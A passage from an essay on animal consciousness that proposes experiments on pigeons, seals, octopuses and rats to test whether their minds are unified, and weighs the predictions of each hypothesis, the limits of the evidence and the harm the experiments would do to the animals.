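If the octopus succeeds, either its brain or the ring of fibres that joins its arms could have combined the information about the textures. To find out which, experimenters could inject a small amount of local anaesthetic to block one route for a few hours, and inject plain seawater on other days as a control.

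If the octopus could still do the task after a block in the ring between the arms, the route through the brain would be enough to combine the textures. If it could still do the task when the three arms had lost contact with the brain, the arms' own network must have combined them, which would support Grasso's description of the connected arms as a second brain.

A failure would be harder to interpret, because blocking an arm's link to the brain also stops the brain from receiving texture information from that arm. The octopus would fail for the same reason a person can't identify a shape with a numb hand. Simple one-arm tasks under the same block would show whether the signal was missing altogether. Electrodes on both sides of the injection would also be needed to check that the drug had blocked the intended fibres and not spread to others.

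### What each hypothesis predicts

| Hypothesis | Pigeon with two pictures | Seal with a half-brain lesson | Octopus with two textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undifferentiated mind | As good as with one eye | Equally strong whichever half is awake | As good as with one arm |
| Integrated mind | As good as with one eye, given enough time | May stay in one half during sleep, but reaches both after full waking | As good as with one arm, unless a block stops the signals |
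| Partly unified mind | Good with some pictures, 75% at most with others | Some lessons reach the other half and others never do | Good with some kinds of touch, 75% at most with others |
| Several subjects | 75% at most, unless the halves share what they see | Stays in the half that learned it | 75% at most, though each arm can learn its own texture |
| No subject of the whole animal | No definite prediction | No definite prediction | No definite prediction |

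The last hypothesis makes no definite prediction because it concerns experience, and local processes might or might not exchange information if there is no subject. The predictions for several subjects assume that each subject's information is private, because two subjects that shared all their information would behave like one.

The undifferentiated and integrated minds make nearly the same predictions, so separating them requires a different kind of test.

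### Changing impulse without changing control

If a rat's impulse to eat is distinct from the control that restrains it, one treatment should weaken the control without changing the impulse, and another should weaken the impulse without changing the control. But both treatments would affect how often the rat holds back, so that measure alone can't show whether the impulse or the control changed. A rat that has just eaten, for example, will resist food more easily even if its self-control hasn't improved.

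Measuring both in the same units would solve this. The experimenters could measure the impulse by counting how many times the rat will press a lever for a given number of pellets. In a separate task, they would put pellets in front of the rat and give it something else it wants, such as time with a companion, if it left them alone. They would add pellets until the rat ate them half the time. At that point the impulse and the control would be equally strong, so the number of times the rat will press the lever for that many pellets would also measure the control.

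Imaginary results show what to look for:

| Rat's condition | Presses one pellet is worth | Pellets at which it gives in half the time | Strength of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 20 | 2 | 40 presses |
| Recently fed | 10 | 4 | 40 presses |
| Suspected control region silenced | 20 | 1 | 20 presses |

The recently fed rat resists more pellets only because it wants each one less. When the region is silenced, the rat wants the food as much as before but gives in sooner. Together these results would be a double dissociation between impulse and control, which should not occur in a mind where wanting and restraint are a single state. The reward for holding back should not be food, because a full stomach would then weaken the reason for waiting as well as the temptation.

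The rat may still be weighing one desire against another, like a dog that leaves a sausage alone because it fears its owner. The experimenters could therefore repeat the procedure with a different impulse, such as attacking an intruder, and a different reward for holding back. This would test whether silencing the same brain region also weakens control over that impulse.

### From joint access to shared experience

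If a pigeon got 180 out of 200 right, it would almost certainly have used both pictures together. But that would not show that it experienced them together, or experienced either one, since an electronic circuit with a few parts can solve the same problem. Birch and colleagues similarly say that combining information from different senses may not strictly require consciousness, although researchers have often linked the two.

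*How to Live in the Moment* distinguishes three ways of getting from human consciousness to animal consciousness, and each would treat the pigeon differently:

- A *theory-heavy* approach starts with a full theory of human consciousness. On global workspace theory, for example, we would have to ask whether the pictures became available to many processes or only to the one that chose a key.
- A *theory-light* approach assumes only a broad connection between consciousness and certain mental abilities. The pigeon's success would matter if the ability to combine two pictures were one of them.
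- A *theory-neutral* approach tries to assume less, and usually argues from similarities between animals and people.

All three would be more informative if the experimenters also gave the same problem to people. They could make the pictures faint or brief enough that people sometimes report seeing both, sometimes one and sometimes neither. If people solved the problem only when they reported seeing both, a pigeon's success would be better evidence that it saw both consciously. If people could also solve it without noticing the pictures, a pigeon's success would be weak evidence about its experience. Even the first result would not show that the pigeon's experience was unified, because solving the problem might require being conscious of each picture but not experiencing the two as a single whole.

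More trials can't close this gap. The factor of 9,300 compares 65% accuracy with guessing, not one subject with two. Suppose that an animal with one subject has an 80% chance of passing the test, and that an animal with two has a 20% chance because they might share information. A pass then multiplies the odds in favour of one subject by

0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

Thousands more trials would make us surer that the animal had passed, but a pass would still multiply the odds by only four. Three independent tests of this strength would multiply them by 64. But if two subjects could pass all three because a structure deep in the brain combined the signals for both, the tests would not be independent, and the second and third passes would add very little.

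A failure to transfer learning between the eyes may also be limited to one kind of task. *Asymmetric visual input and route recapitulation in homing pigeons* reports that pigeons that had learned a route home with one eye did not retrace it when they flew with only the other, although pigeons can transfer much of what they learn about colours. To follow a route, a bird must remember what each landmark looks like and which way to turn there. The pigeons may have recognised the landmarks with the second eye but forgotten the turns.

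An animal's age could also affect the results. Hansen (2024), in *Modelling developments in consciousness within a multidimensional framework*, argues that researchers should track how capacities such as unity change over an animal's life instead of treating adults as representative of the species. Young pigeons might therefore fail because their connections haven't finished developing.

*How to Live in the Moment* argues that no single result in this field can decisively confirm or refute a theory, so evidence has to accumulate. Some patterns of results would still justify fairly strong conclusions. If pigeons combined many kinds of pictures as well with two eyes as with one, and a separate test showed that impulse and control can change independently, we could reasonably call a pigeon's mind integrated, at least in how it uses information. If people also turned out to need conscious vision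 for the same problems, we would have some reason to think the pigeon's experience was unified too.

Repeated failures alone would not show that there are several subjects. Each half should also be able to learn the combination rule by itself, keep its own preferences over time, and go on failing to share information even when the animal has plenty of time and loses food by not sharing. If only some kinds of information failed to cross, partial unity of access would describe the animal better. To favour several subjects over none, we would also need evidence that each half was conscious, such as each half performing well alone on tasks that people can do only consciously.

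### Which experiments are worth the harm

These experiments would harm the animals to different degrees. In pigeon experiments, researchers usually keep the birds hungry for months, at about 80 to 90% of their normal weight. In their 2025 two-eye conflict study, Manns and colleagues needed an average of 67 daily sessions just to train each bird, and their experiment with photographs took an average of 142.

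The helmet requires surgery. Wittek and colleagues anaesthetised their pigeons, cemented a plastic mount to each skull, and gave the birds pain relief for three days and a month to recover. The conflict study avoided surgery by using cardboard caps attached to soft rings glued around the eyes. Similar caps could hold polarising filters, so that each eye saw only one of two overlapping pictures, much as in Trevarthen's experiments with monkeys.

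With ordinary polarising filters, each eye would see some of the other eye's picture when the bird tilted its head. At a tilt of θ, a fraction sin²θ of the other picture's light gets through, which is about 12% at 20 degrees. Circular polarising filters largely avoid this problem. Experimenters could reasonably try them first and use the helmet only if the bird's results depended on the tilt of its head.

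The case for these experiments is weaker because the seals would need electrodes and the octopuses would need injections near important nerves. An octopus might be frightened when it loses control of an arm, even if the injection doesn't hurt. A reversible block is still better than cutting the nerve because the animal can recover. It also lets researchers compare the same octopus with and without the block instead of using two groups.

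Uncertainty about how many subjects an animal contains is a reason for caution. If an animal contains two, a painful procedure may hurt both. If Sperry was right that cutting the corpus callosum creates a second conscious mind, surgeons who repeat his operation may be creating an extra subject that can suffer, and counting only the animals in the study would greatly understate their responsibility.

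Running the controls first can also prevent unnecessary harm. Researchers need only a removable eye cap to test whether a pigeon can learn the combination rule with one eye, and they can test an octopus with two textures on one arm without any injection. If the animals can't learn these simpler versions, there is no reason to go on to the invasive ones.
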